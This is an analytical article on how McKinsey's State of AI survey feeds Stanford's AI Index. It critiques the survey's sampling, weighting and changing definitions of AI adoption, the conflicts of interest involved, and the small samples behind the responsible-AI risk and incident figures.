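# McKinsey's State of AI survey in Stanford's AI Index reports

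## What the AI Index and McKinsey's survey are, and how they are connected

The AI Index is an annual report of statistics on artificial intelligence (AI), such as the number of research papers and the amount investors put into start-ups. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes it. One of its best-known figures, the share of organizations that use AI, comes from a survey by the management consultancy McKinsey & Company. McKinsey has run the survey since 2017 under several names and now calls it the State of AI survey. McKinsey writes the questions, surveys the respondents and does most of the calculations, and Stanford charts the results for the Index's readers.

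### The AI Index

The AI Index began in 2017 as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project. AI100 started in December 2014 with a plan to assess AI and its effects on society at intervals for a century, as Grosz and Stone recount in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). AI100 published its first report in September 2016. The Index is annual and favors quantitative data. Its ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), appeared in April 2026.

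A small staff compiles the report under a steering committee of people from universities and companies. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute, lead the 2026 committee. Its members include Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic and James Manyika of Google and the University of Oxford. People with a commercial interest in AI therefore help steer the report, regardless of McKinsey's role.

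The project's home page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, gives the mission as providing "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data" to policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the general public. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) used the same phrase. The staff "track, collate, distill, and visualize" data, most of which others have collected. Their investment figures come from the data company Quid, their figures on AI companies' revenue from the research group Epoch AI, and some of their labor-market data from LinkedIn and Lightcast. They occasionally collect data themselves, as in their 2020 survey of universities about AI courses. For data on the use of AI inside companies, they rely mainly on McKinsey.

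The AI Index is useful because it compiles scattered figures in one free document with downloadable chart data, and many people rely on it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists citations in *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*, references in hundreds of academic papers, and briefings for companies such as IBM and Wells Fargo. But a compiled figure can be no more reliable than the survey it comes from, which most of those readers never see.

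### How the State of AI survey works

The latest round ran online from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and 1,719 people in 97 countries responded. McKinsey published the results that August in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

Each respondent answers for a whole organization, and the central question is whether it regularly uses AI in at least one business function, meaning a department or type of work such as marketing, IT or manufacturing. A "percentage of organizations" in this survey is therefore a percentage of respondents who say so about their employer. Most respondents are senior. Of the 1,490 who use AI in their own jobs and whose rank McKinsey reports, 72 percent are top executives (654) or executives and senior managers (424). A chief executive may know about every official project but not how staff use chatbots, while someone in a lower position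 may know one department well and guess about the rest.

McKinsey asks many of the later questions only of people who have reported regular use, who were 1,521 of the 1,719 respondents in 2026. For some results it "rebases" the answers to the full sample. If 40 percent of users give an answer and users make up nine-tenths of the sample, the rebased figure is 36 percent. Anyone comparing two percentages from the report has to check the footnotes for the base of each.

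Many of the survey's respondents work at large companies. In the breakdown by revenue, 595 work at organizations with at least $1 billion a year, 1,035 work at smaller ones, and 89 are in neither group. *The state of AI in 2026* gives the share at billion-dollar organizations as 36 percent, far above such companies' share of all businesses in any country. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) also describes McKinsey's data as skewed toward large enterprises. Some of the industry groups are very small. The results on AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) rest on 230 people in professional services but only 44 in insurance, where, before any weighting, one respondent shifts the result by more than two percentage points.

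McKinsey does adjust the answers by weighting, that is, by counting some more than others so that the sample better resembles the population it stands for. The weights follow each country's contribution to world GDP. McKinsey prints no formula, but on the usual reading of such a scheme it would be:

weight of one answer = country's share of GDP ÷ country's share of respondents

If a country has 20 percent of the GDP and 10 percent of the respondents, each answer from there counts double. If it has 5 percent of the GDP and 10 percent of the respondents, each answer counts half. This stops a country with many respondents from dominating the total. The weighting does not adjust for company size, industry or enthusiasm for AI, so within one country, an answer from a global bank counts as much as one from a twenty-person firm. The result is roughly an average over the people who answered, tilted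 toward rich and populous countries. It does not measure the share of the world's firms that use AI or the share of workers whose employers do.

About a third of the 2026 respondents, 552 people, had also taken part in 2025. Tinkoff and colleagues repeated their comparison of expected and actual job cuts within this group and found the same pattern as in the full sample. This makes it less likely that a change between the two years merely reflects different people answering. It cannot show that the respondents resemble business at large, because people who were unrepresentative in 2025 will mostly have been unrepresentative in 2026 too.

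McKinsey's 2026 report ends with a three-sentence note on its method. The note gives "differences in response rates" as the reason for weighting, but it doesn't state any response rate, how many people McKinsey invited, or how McKinsey found them.

An earlier report, *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), gives more detail in an appendix, which includes a statement from McKinsey on that year's survey. The firm invited 20,466 people and 2,135 answered, a response rate of a little over 10 percent. All of them belonged to a panel of more than 30,000 registered users of McKinsey's website who had volunteered for its research.

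McKinsey still keeps such a panel, which it has elsewhere said has more than 33,000 members. Executives and professionals can apply on the sign-up page by filling in a questionnaire about themselves. The surveys are in English. Members need not name their employer, which leaves McKinsey little to check their answers against. In return for taking part, they get an early look at results, invitations to webcasts and a private LinkedIn group. Savanta, an outside company, administers the recruitment questionnaire, according to a privacy notice effective July 1, 2026 (McKinsey, 2026). The 2026 respondents probably came from this panel. The 552 repeat participants are consistent with that, but the published report does not confirm it.

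If respondents volunteered by registering on McKinsey's website, the survey is an opt-in sample. The usual margin of error assumes that researchers know each person's chance of being in the sample, which they don't with volunteers. It is reasonable to suspect that people who register on a consultancy's website and answer its questions about management trends work at companies quicker than average to try new technology, but nothing McKinsey publishes about the survey allows anyone to estimate how much quicker.

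### How the figures and the people move between the two

McKinsey's survey was in the Index by the second edition, in 2018, when Shoham and colleagues gave it four pages of charts. Their appendix states that McKinsey wrote, filled and analyzed the survey. McKinsey gave the Index team the percentage of respondents who chose each answer to two questions, and the team asked for a breakdown by region. The team then added the percentages for two answers, "embedded" in at least one function and "embedded" across several, to get the share they charted. They worked from these totals and do not mention having the individual responses.

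James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, sat on the steering committee that year. The 2021 edition lists him on the committee with the same affiliation, and its acknowledgments include Brittany Presten of the institute among the contributors of data and advice. By the 2025 edition, Manyika was affiliated with Google and Oxford. He has stayed on the committee, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 committee list includes anyone from McKinsey.

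The working relationship has if anything grown closer since. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI lists seven McKinsey employees under contributing organizations, including Presten. The 2026 edition credits McKinsey & Company as a data provider and names six employees. Michael Chui and Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote McKinsey's 2026 report, are also listed as contributors to the Index's 2026 economy chapter. Heather Hanselman, who edited the McKinsey report, appears in the acknowledgments of the Index's 2018, 2025 and 2026 editions. The two organizations have also gone beyond sharing data by jointly running a separate survey on responsible AI, the practices meant to make AI systems safe and fair.

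McKinsey does not seem to fund the AI Index. The Index separates its "supporting partners" from its data and research partners, and shows both groups as logos. An unofficial wiki, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, names the organizations behind the 2026 logos and lists McKinsey as a data partner. Its list of funders includes Google, OpenAI and the US National Science Foundation, but not McKinsey. The acknowledgments in both recent editions are consistent with this.

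The calendar causes some confusion. Recent editions come out in spring and carry the previous year's survey, so the edition of April 2026 reports answers that McKinsey collected between June 25 and July 29, 2025. The 2026 round described above came out four months after that edition, too late for it. (The 2018 edition is an exception: it appeared in December and used a survey from February of the same year.)

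### The independence question

McKinsey sells advice on AI. Dan Tinkoff and Lieven Van der Veken, who wrote its 2026 report with two others, are global leaders of QuantumBlack, the firm's AI business. The report closes by favoring companies that "transform their businesses" over those that merely adopt tools, and clients hire consultancies to plan such transformations. A survey in which nearly everyone has already adopted AI also helps sell that advice, because executives who haven't adopted it learn that their competitors have. McKinsey thus profits from demand for AI and supplies one of the main measures of that demand, which the AI Index then charts under Stanford's name.

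McKinsey's commercial interest can bias the survey without anyone inventing a number, through choices that are each defensible: whom to invite, how little use counts as use, and which result to put first. There is some evidence against the cruder charge that the firm is intent on hype. The same McKinsey report says that only 37 percent of respondents credit AI with any contribution to operating profit, no more than the year before, and that last year's respondents overestimated job cuts. A firm intent on hype could have buried both findings. Still, this is weaker evidence of candor than it looks, because companies that use AI and earn nothing from it are potential clients for a consulting firm.

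Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes in its introduction that much AI data comes from organizations "with a stake in the technology's success", and offers the Index as an independent alternative. It addresses this problem in McKinsey's data only through labels. The adoption charts name the McKinsey survey as the source, and the economy chapter cautions that survey results are self-reported and "directional rather than comprehensive".

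Stanford names the source of the number on the chart, and readers of the caution should not treat the number as a census. But the mission commits Stanford to vetting its data, which takes more than naming the source. In 2018, the staff had only percentages, so they could not have recalculated the weights or checked who had answered.

The wording of the caution also misses the main worry, which is that the firm conducting the survey has a conflict of interest. "Self-reported" refers to the risk that respondents misjudge their own employers. "Directional" implies that readers should trust the trend more than the level, which is good advice only if any bias in the survey stays about the same from year to year. The caution appears on page 193, but the co-chairs' message on page 3 gives the adoption figure without it.

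Outsiders could judge how much any of this matters if they had the response rate, a description of how respondents were recruited, and the weights. McKinsey disclosed the first two in 2018.

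## How the reported share of organizations using AI rose from 20 to 88 percent

Stanford charts AI use in organizations as a single line, from McKinsey's figure of 20 percent for 2017 to its figure of 88 percent for 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because McKinsey changed its definition of use three times in that period and the 2017 figure comes from a different survey with different respondents.

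| Survey year | Share of respondents | What counted as using AI | AI Index edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20% | Using AI in a core part of the business or at scale | Start of the line in the 2025 and 2026 charts |
| 2018 | 47% | Embedding at least one AI capability in business processes or products | 2018 (as "about half"), 2019 |
| 2019 | 58% | Same as 2018 | 2019, 2021 |
| 2020 | 50% | Having adopted AI in at least one function | 2021 (as "over 50%") |
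| 2021 | 56% | Same as 2020 | 2022 |
| 2022 | 50% | Same as 2020 | 2023 |
| 2023 | 55% | Same as 2020 | 2024, 2025 |
| Early 2024 | 72% | Same as 2020 | Absent from the 2025 edition |
| Later in 2024 | 78% | Same as 2020 | 2025, 2026 |
| 2025 | 88% | Regular use of AI in at least one function | 2026 |
| 2026 | 89% | Same as 2025 | Too late for the 2026 edition |

The definitions come from a note under Tinkoff and colleagues' chart of the series. In the table, the usual one-year lag between survey and edition is assumed for the 2021 to 2023 surveys.

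The reported share rose by 68 percentage points, from 20 to 88 percent. Of that increase, 39 points came in periods when the survey's definition of AI use stayed the same, with 11 between 2018 and 2019 and 28 between 2020 and late 2024. The other 29 points are the net result of a rise of 27, a fall of 8 and a rise of 10, each between two surveys that worded the definition differently.

### From 20 to 47: a different survey

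The rise from 20 to 47 percent is the least trustworthy part of the series. According to a footnote in *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), McKinsey's report on its 2018 survey, the 20 percent comes from a 2017 survey of top executives at 3,073 companies in ten countries. They could answer that their company was exploring AI through research or pilots, using it but not in a core part of the business or at scale, or using it in a core part or at scale. Only the third answer counts toward the 20 percent, so a bank that ran just one fraud-detection model in a side business was counted as not using AI.

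In 2018 McKinsey asked people of all ranks about nine named technologies. An organization now counted if it had embedded any one of them in the standard processes of a single business function. The list was broad and included physical robots, autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation, which is software that follows fixed rules to do clerical work such as copying data between programs. McKinsey acknowledged that some people would not call robotic process automation AI, but it was among the three most common technologies on the list, and at least 20 percent of respondents said their companies had embedded it.

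Some of the 27-point rise may well be new AI use. The published figures offer no way to separate it from the lower bar.

### From 2018 to 2023: little growth

The 2019 figure of 58 percent, from McKinsey's *Global AI Survey*, uses the same definition as the earlier figure of 47 percent, but part of the increase probably reflects differences in who responded. Retail rose from 25 to 60 percent in a single year, and it seems implausible that a third of the world's retailers embedded AI in that time. The retail group was also small, with only 46 respondents who had at least a pilot under way answering the 2018 question about business functions.

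A year later the share fell to half of organizations, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020). The drop presumably came from a change in the survey's definition rather than from companies abandoning AI. McKinsey had previously counted organizations that had "embedded" a capability, but now counted those that had "adopted" AI in at least one function. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) said the results suggested no increase and warned readers that the 2019 survey had asked about adoption "differently".

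The direction of the change is odd, because "adopted" doesn't sound stricter than "embedded". One possible explanation is that a list of named technologies reminds respondents of uses they would otherwise overlook. A manager whose firm automates its invoices will tick the box for robotic process automation, but may not think of the firm as having adopted AI. Whatever the reason, how strict a new wording sounds doesn't reliably predict its effect on the answers.

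Over the next three years, while the wording of the question stayed the same, the figure rose from 50 to 56 percent, fell back to 50 and then rose to 55. The fall in 2022 probably reflects a different mix of respondents rather than 6 percent of organizations giving up AI. A change of five or six points between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that AI use has changed.

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI describes business use of AI as "stagnating between 2017 and 2023", although the reported share rose from 20 to 55 percent over those years. "Between 2019 and 2023" would have been correct. The original wording is defensible only if the 2017 figure is discarded, and in that case the figure should not be on the chart.

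### From 55 to 78: the best-supported rise

The rise from 55 percent in 2023 to 78 percent in late 2024 is the strongest evidence of growth in the series. The definition did not change, and the increase is about four times the size of the earlier fluctuations. No region had reached 66 percent in 2023, but in the next survey more than two-thirds of respondents in nearly every region reported adoption, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024).

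McKinsey ran its survey twice in 2024. The share of organizations using AI was 72 percent in the first round, early in the year, and 78 percent in the second. Stanford HAI mentions that the year's analysis drew on two surveys with 2,854 respondents in total, but reports only the 78 percent figure. The Index therefore shows a single rise of 23 points, 17 of which had already appeared in the first round.

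Generative AI, such as ChatGPT and other systems that produce text, images or code, accounts for much of the rise. The share of respondents whose organizations regularly used it went from 33 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024. It also changed what respondents were likely to think of as "AI". In 2018 a typical example was a machine-learning model or a robot that a company had built into a process. In 2024 the most common use of generative AI was help with marketing content, which 27 percent of respondents reported. The definition of AI use stayed the same, but meeting it became much cheaper and easier.

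### From 78 to 88: "regular use"

For the 2025 survey, McKinsey changed the definition again, to regular use of AI in at least one function, and the share rose ten points to 88 percent. The new wording appears stricter, because an organization that bought an AI tool and left it unused has arguably adopted AI but does not use it regularly. If respondents read the question that way, the change lowered the reported figure, and the real increase was larger than ten points.

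They may not have read it that way. "Adopted" suggests a decision by the organization, while "regular use" could also cover employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative. In 2020, the figure also moved opposite to the direction the wording suggested.

The generative AI figures are a better check, because Stanford HAI already described them in terms of regular use in 2024. They rose eight points in 2025, from 71 to 79 percent, with no apparent change of definition, so the new wording probably did not inflate the main series by much.

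The 2026 figure of 89 percent is based on the 2025 definition and is essentially unchanged from 88 percent. The share can't rise much further, so other survey questions will be needed to measure further growth in AI use.

### No note on Stanford's chart

McKinsey disclosed the changes by printing the definitions with its results in *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), in early 2024, and in 2026. Anyone copying the series from those reports could see the definitions.

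Stanford HAI includes no such note beside the 2026 chart or in the surrounding text. The chart's title describes every point from 2017 to 2025 as the share of respondents who say their organization "uses AI in at least one function". That paraphrase is fair for recent years but poor for 2017, when the figure left out many organizations that used AI in one function. The 2025 edition's chart has the same title and also lacks a note. Other footnotes in the 2026 chapter explain which industries count as "advanced" and why some bars do not add up to 100 percent, so lack of space can't be the reason for the omission.

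A one-sentence note like the one Stanford's team wrote in 2021 would fix this. Without it, readers have no reason to doubt that the line measures the same thing throughout.

### Slips in the retelling

People introduced some errors when they restated McKinsey's figures. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) says in its highlights that 58 percent of "large companies surveyed" had adopted AI, up from 47 percent in 2018. But McKinsey describes its 2018 respondents as representing the full range of company sizes, and it gives the 58 percent for respondents in general, not just those at large companies.

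*2019 AI report tracks profound growth*, a summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy, later repeated the phrase as "58% of large companies", without the word "surveyed". This omission turned a result about survey respondents into a claim about large companies in general.

In the 2026 edition, the highlights of the economy chapter put generative AI use at 70 percent of organizations, but the text and chart twenty pages later both give 79 percent. The higher figure is almost certainly correct, because the text describes growth and the 2024 figure was already 71 percent. The highlights also date a fall of nearly 20 percent in the employment of young software developers from 2024, whereas the chapter measures it from a peak in 2022. Both mismatches suggest hasty editing. Errors in the highlights matter more than errors deep in a chapter, because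 many people who cite a 400-page report read only the highlights.

Tinkoff and colleagues at McKinsey also give the wrong number of respondents under two charts of 2026 answers about jobs. They list 1,753, which was the number for 2025, instead of 1,521.

### What the 88 percent leaves out

An organization counts toward the 88 percent whether just one of its departments regularly uses a chatbot or it has rebuilt its operations around AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports that most organizations had not yet embedded AI deeply enough to see material benefits across the enterprise.

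McKinsey also asks organizations how far they have progressed with AI. In 2025, among those using AI, 32 percent were experimenting, 30 percent were piloting and 38 percent had at least begun scaling, McKinsey's term for use that has moved past trials. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the scaling group grew to 44 percent in 2026. Since 88 percent of respondents' organizations used AI, that is about 39 percent of all respondents.

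Larger companies report scaling AI more often than smaller ones. In the 2025 data that Stanford HAI charts, about half of respondents at companies with revenue of $5 billion or more said their companies were scaling AI or had fully scaled it, compared with about 30 percent at companies with revenue under $100 million. The gap was similar in the 2026 survey, at 54 percent for organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue and a third for smaller ones.

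AI agents were much less widely used in mid-2025. In nearly every business function, a single-digit percentage of respondents reported scaled use. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two-thirds or more reported no use. Technology companies were well ahead, with 24 percent scaling agents in software engineering. Stanford HAI includes the single-digit result in the same highlight as the 88 percent figure.

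Agent use has since grown, mostly at large organizations. In 2026, 40 percent of respondents at billion-dollar organizations said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the figure stayed at 22 percent. These percentages are higher than the single-digit figures for individual functions because they count organizations that scale agents in any function. In 2026, the highest figure for a single function was 12 percent across organizations of all sizes.

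Although reported use of AI has risen, the share of respondents crediting it with any contribution to operating profit stayed at about 37 percent in 2026. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. Both can be true if the time saved goes into work that doesn't affect profit, or if the cost of the tools offsets the gain. Respondents may also overrate their productivity.

Only about 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and also called its impact significant. Tinkoff and colleagues describe this as a share of all respondents, but the group has 92 members, which is 6 percent of the AI users and a little over 5 percent of the full sample. Weighting could explain the difference. If the 6 percent is a share of AI users, the 37 percent who see any effect on profit may be too, and the corresponding share of all respondents would be nearer a third.

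### The forecast of job cuts

Stanford HAI also highlighted the 2025 survey's finding that a third of organizations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year. The exact figure was 32 percent, and McKinsey asked only respondents whose organizations used AI. As a share of everyone surveyed, it would be about 28 percent. Most of those who expected cuts thought they would affect 3 to 10 percent of staff. Of those asked, 43 percent expected little or no change and 13 percent expected an increase. The chapter describes the 43 percent as "most respondents", although they were less than half.

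A year later, 14 percent of respondents at organizations using AI told McKinsey that it had contributed to an overall decline in staff, less than half the share that had expected one. Two-thirds reported little or no AI-related change. Respondents may have missed some cuts, since they may not connect AI with a vacancy that the company never filled, and 13 percent said they did not know.

Respondents already expected job cuts in 2019, when 34 percent of those at organizations that had adopted AI or planned to do so thought it would shrink their workforce within three years. In the same survey, 13 percent reported an AI-related workforce cut of 3 percent or more in the previous year, and 17 percent reported an increase of that size. In the 2026 figures, the share reporting cuts is nearly unchanged at 14 percent, while the share reporting increases has fallen by about half, to 8 percent. The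 comparison is rough because the sample and the questions have changed.

Of the 2026 respondents, 39 percent expect job cuts in the year ahead. Given how the previous forecast turned out, their expectation is better evidence of what managers believe about AI than of how many jobs it will eliminate.

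## What the AI Index reports about companies' AI risks, and which surveys it comes from

The AI Index also reports which AI risks companies worry about, what they do about them, and how often something goes wrong. These figures come from three surveys that used different questions and sampled different people, so they do not form one trend.

### Three surveys

For the 2019 and 2021 editions, the Index team took its data on companies' AI risks from McKinsey's State of AI survey, which is also the source of the adoption series. In the 2021 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that only a minority of companies acknowledged the risks of AI and even fewer were taking steps against them. Cybersecurity was the only risk that most respondents said their organizations considered relevant. Most changes since 2019 were not statistically significant, meaning they could be due to chance differences in who answered.

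For the 2024 edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, Reuel (2024) instead used a survey that she and other Stanford researchers had run with Accenture, another consultancy. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in February and March 2024, they surveyed 1,000 organizations with revenue of about $500 million or more. They accepted answers only from top executives with insight into decisions on responsible AI (RAI), and focused on companies that had identified specific AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years. Such companies are more likely than others to call a risk relevant. An outside firm recruited the executives, partly through LinkedIn, and rewarded them for taking part. Reuel and her co-authors acknowledge that the sample may not represent the companies they wanted to study.

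The 2025 and 2026 editions rely mainly on the RAI survey, which the AI Index and McKinsey ran together. It is separate from the State of AI survey, but the charts credit only a "McKinsey & Company Survey", so readers could easily assume that these charts and the adoption figures come from the same survey. The 2025 edition's chapter on responsible AI also includes a second round of the Stanford–Accenture survey, which covered 1,500 organizations.

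In the Stanford–Accenture survey, 47 percent of organizations called security a relevant risk in early 2024. In the RAI survey of the same year, 66 percent did. Treating the two surveys as one series would make concern appear to rise by 19 percentage points within months, when only the respondents and the list of risks had changed.

Comparisons within one survey can also mislead. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reports that the share of companies concerned about financial risks rose from 12 to 50 percent between the two Stanford–Accenture rounds, by far the largest increase. But in their paper on the first round, Reuel and colleagues report the 12 percent figure for "organizational/business" risks. If the label changed between rounds, that may explain much of the increase.

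### Who answered the RAI survey

The first RAI round had 759 respondents, working in law, data and AI, engineering, risk, finance and other fields. Stanford HAI puts the number of countries at "over 30" in the chapter and 38 in its appendix. The second round was smaller, covering approximately 500 organizations from December 2025 to January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI calls the two rounds 2024 and 2025, while McKinsey calls them 2025 and 2026, so someone reading both could mistake them for three rounds.

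Neither round's results can be generalized to the whole world, because the survey has no responses from China. The two rounds may also have surveyed different kinds of people. In the second, all respondents had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. McKinsey mentions no such condition for the first. If the condition was new, some of the reported progress could come from surveying more people whose job is to make that progress.

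### The maturity score

McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, turns the answers into a score using its own "AI Trust Maturity Model". A score of 1 means a company has developed basic RAI practices, 2 means it is integrating them into its work, 3 means it has all the necessary practices in place, and 4 means it has a comprehensive program in full operation. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 between the rounds, so the typical company is still integrating its practices.

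McKinsey changed its maturity model between the two rounds. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, McKinsey's account of the first round, lists four dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, and operating model. For the second round, McKinsey listed governance instead of operating model and added a fifth dimension for the control of AI agents. Only about 30 percent of organizations reached level 3 on agents, so if McKinsey included that dimension in the average, it probably lowered the score. In that case, the score could have risen by more than 0.3 if the model had stayed the same.

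McKinsey's account of the first round gives the United States a score of 2.4, but in the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1 for that round and 2.2 for the next. Either the rest of the region scored far below the United States, or someone recalculated the earlier scores. Until McKinsey or Stanford HAI explains the difference, small regional changes are not worth interpreting.

McKinsey also reports that organizations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI have higher maturity scores and are more likely to credit AI with a sizable share of profit. It presents this as evidence that the investment creates value. Company size is an obvious alternative explanation, because very large companies have more money for responsible AI and for everything else that makes AI profitable. In the 2026 edition's data, 41 percent of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue expected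 to spend $25 million or more, while most of those under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million.

### Relevant risks and mitigated risks

Respondents to the RAI survey marked which risks were relevant to their organizations and which ones their organizations were actively working to reduce. The table gives the main results as percentages of respondents, and the gap is the difference between the two percentages. The option "unintended actions", added in 2025, covers things an AI system does on its own that nobody intended.

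| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Mitigated, 2024 | Gap, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2025 | Gap, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60 | 55 | 5 | 74 | 71 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 66 | 53 | 13 | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63 | 50 | 13 | 63 | 53 | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 60 | 46 | 14 | 54 | 44 | 10 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 57 | 38 | 19 | 51 | 40 | 11 |
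| Unintended actions | – | – | – | 44 | 29 | 15 |
| Organizational reputation | 45 | 29 | 16 | 37 | 22 | 15 |
| Explainability | 40 | 31 | 9 | 36 | 29 | 7 |
| Equity and fairness | 34 | 26 | 8 | 30 | 23 | 7 |

In its 2025 highlights, Stanford HAI concluded from the first round that "mitigation efforts lag". This is literally correct, because fewer respondents reported mitigating each risk than considered it relevant, but the gap is a poor measure of how well companies are protected. The same highlight puts concern about inaccuracy at 64 percent and about cybersecurity at 60 percent, but the chart shows 60 and 66 percent, respectively.

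Any effort to mitigate a risk counts, so the figures don't show how much companies do. A bank that reminds its staff to check a chatbot's answers and one that tests every model before release can both report that they mitigate inaccuracy. McKinsey describes the 55 percent for inaccuracy as organizations "investing in reducing" it, which could mean they have set aside money but not yet built anything.

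The gap is also small when few people see the risk, because a company that has never considered, for example, whether its hiring software discriminates adds nothing to it. In 2025 the gap was 7 points for fairness and 11 for cybersecurity, which makes companies look better at handling fairness, although only 23 percent of respondents reported any work on it, against 61 percent for cybersecurity.

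The gap between the share of organizations that consider a risk relevant and the share mitigating it can narrow without any more mitigation. For privacy, the gap shrank from 14 points to 10 even though the share mitigating the risk fell from 46 to 44 percent, because the share calling it relevant fell more. For intellectual property, the gap shrank by 8 points, 6 of which came from fewer respondents seeing a risk. Inaccuracy is a clearer case of progress, since concern rose by 14 points and mitigation by 16.

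Dividing the share of organizations mitigating a risk by the share that consider it relevant gives a fairer comparison between risks, assuming that companies mitigate only the risks they consider relevant. In 2025, about 96 percent of the organizations concerned about inaccuracy were mitigating it, compared with 66 percent for unintended actions and 59 percent for reputation. McKinsey says the gaps are especially pronounced for intellectual property and privacy, but they are wider for reputation and unintended actions. Unintended actions deserve more attention because companies are giving AI agents more freedom to act.

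The Stanford–Accenture survey is a better test of whether mitigation lags. Reuel and colleagues asked about specific measures, such as reducing bias or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and only for risks that the respondent had already called relevant. Each measure scored 100 if it was in full operation and 0 otherwise. The average company scored around 35, meaning it had fully put in place only about a third of the listed measures for those risks. Consistent with this, the 2024 edition reports that the share of companies with more than half the measures in full operation was 25 percent in Asia, 18 percent in Europe and 17 percent in North America.

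The scoring gives no credit for a half-finished measure, and a company may not need every measure on the list. Even so, these results are much stronger evidence than the RAI survey that mitigation lagged in 2024, and they suggest that the lag was larger than a gap of 5 or 13 points implies.

### The small numbers behind the incident figures

In both rounds of the RAI survey, 8 percent of respondents said their organization had experienced an AI incident. Stanford HAI nevertheless writes in the 2026 edition that organizations "reported an increase in the number of AI-related incidents". Its evidence is that, among organizations with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent.

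Those percentages describe very few organizations. Eight percent of 759 is about 61 organizations. Of these, 42 percent, or about 26, had one or two incidents in 2024, and 30 percent, or about 18, had three to five. In the second round, 8 percent of 500 is about 40 organizations, so the reported rise from 30 to 50 percent is a rise from about 18 organizations to about 20.

The actual rise may have been zero. Working backward from the rounded percentages, the group sizes that fit all of the published results are 64 organizations in 2024 and 38 in 2025, provided McKinsey did not weight the answers. These are the implied counts:

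| Number of incidents | Organizations, 2024 | Organizations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27 (42%) | 11 (29%) |
| 3–5 | 19 (30%) | 19 (50%) |
| 6–9 | 8 (13%) | 5 (13%) |
| 10 or more | 7 (11%) | 3 (8%) |
| Unknown | 3 (5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 64 | 38 |

On these counts, 19 organizations reported three to five incidents in each round. The percentage rose because the second survey was smaller and fewer organizations in it reported one or two incidents.

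A smaller sample can still show a real change. If both groups were random samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 20-point rise would run from about 1 to 40 points. But the samples are not random, and this rise is the largest of the five changes on the chart, so it is the one most likely to be partly due to chance.

The total number of incidents is more informative. If we take the middle of each range and count "10 or more" as ten, each round had about 32 incidents per 100 organizations surveyed. This estimate is rough, but it agrees with McKinsey's description of the frequency of incidents as stable. McKinsey's interpretation of the joint survey is more cautious than Stanford's on this point, and better supported.

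The drop in confidence is somewhat more convincing. The share of affected organizations that rated their response to incidents as good or excellent fell from 67 to 42 percent, or from about 43 of 64 organizations to 16 of 38. McKinsey describes this more alarmingly, saying that almost 60 percent had "satisfactory or negative views" of the response, though more than half of that group had answered "satisfactory".

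### Why 8 percent may be too low

Stanford HAI uses the definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
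- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

This leaves out many ordinary failures. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, or an analyst spots an invented figure before a report goes out, that does not count as an incident. Organizations outside the 8 percent that reported an incident may therefore still have had trouble with AI. Some respondents will also not know about incidents elsewhere in their company, and some may not want to tell a consultancy about a breach of the law.

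The Stanford–Accenture results in the 2025 edition are much higher than the 8 percent reported four pages earlier. Stanford HAI reports that 56 percent of respondents had experienced adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail or misbehave. Privacy violations follow at 55 percent, unintended decisions at 51, biased models at 47 and performance failures at 46. The chapter does not compare these figures with the 8 percent.

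Several differences make the Stanford–Accenture figures higher. They cover two years, while the RAI survey's count covers one. The companies are large and more alert to AI risk than most, and an attack can count even if it harms nobody. It is unclear whether the 56 percent is a share of all 1,500 organizations or only of those that had an incident. If it is the latter, the two surveys need not conflict. Either number, if quoted as "the share of companies with AI incidents", should come with its definition and period.

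Public records give another reason for caution. Counting each answer at the bottom of its range, the 64 organizations in the first RAI round reported at least 202 incidents in a year. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog that relies largely on media reports, recorded 233 worldwide in 2024. The database probably misses many incidents, and respondents probably also counted some events much milder than the OECD's definition allows.

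### Companies without RAI policies

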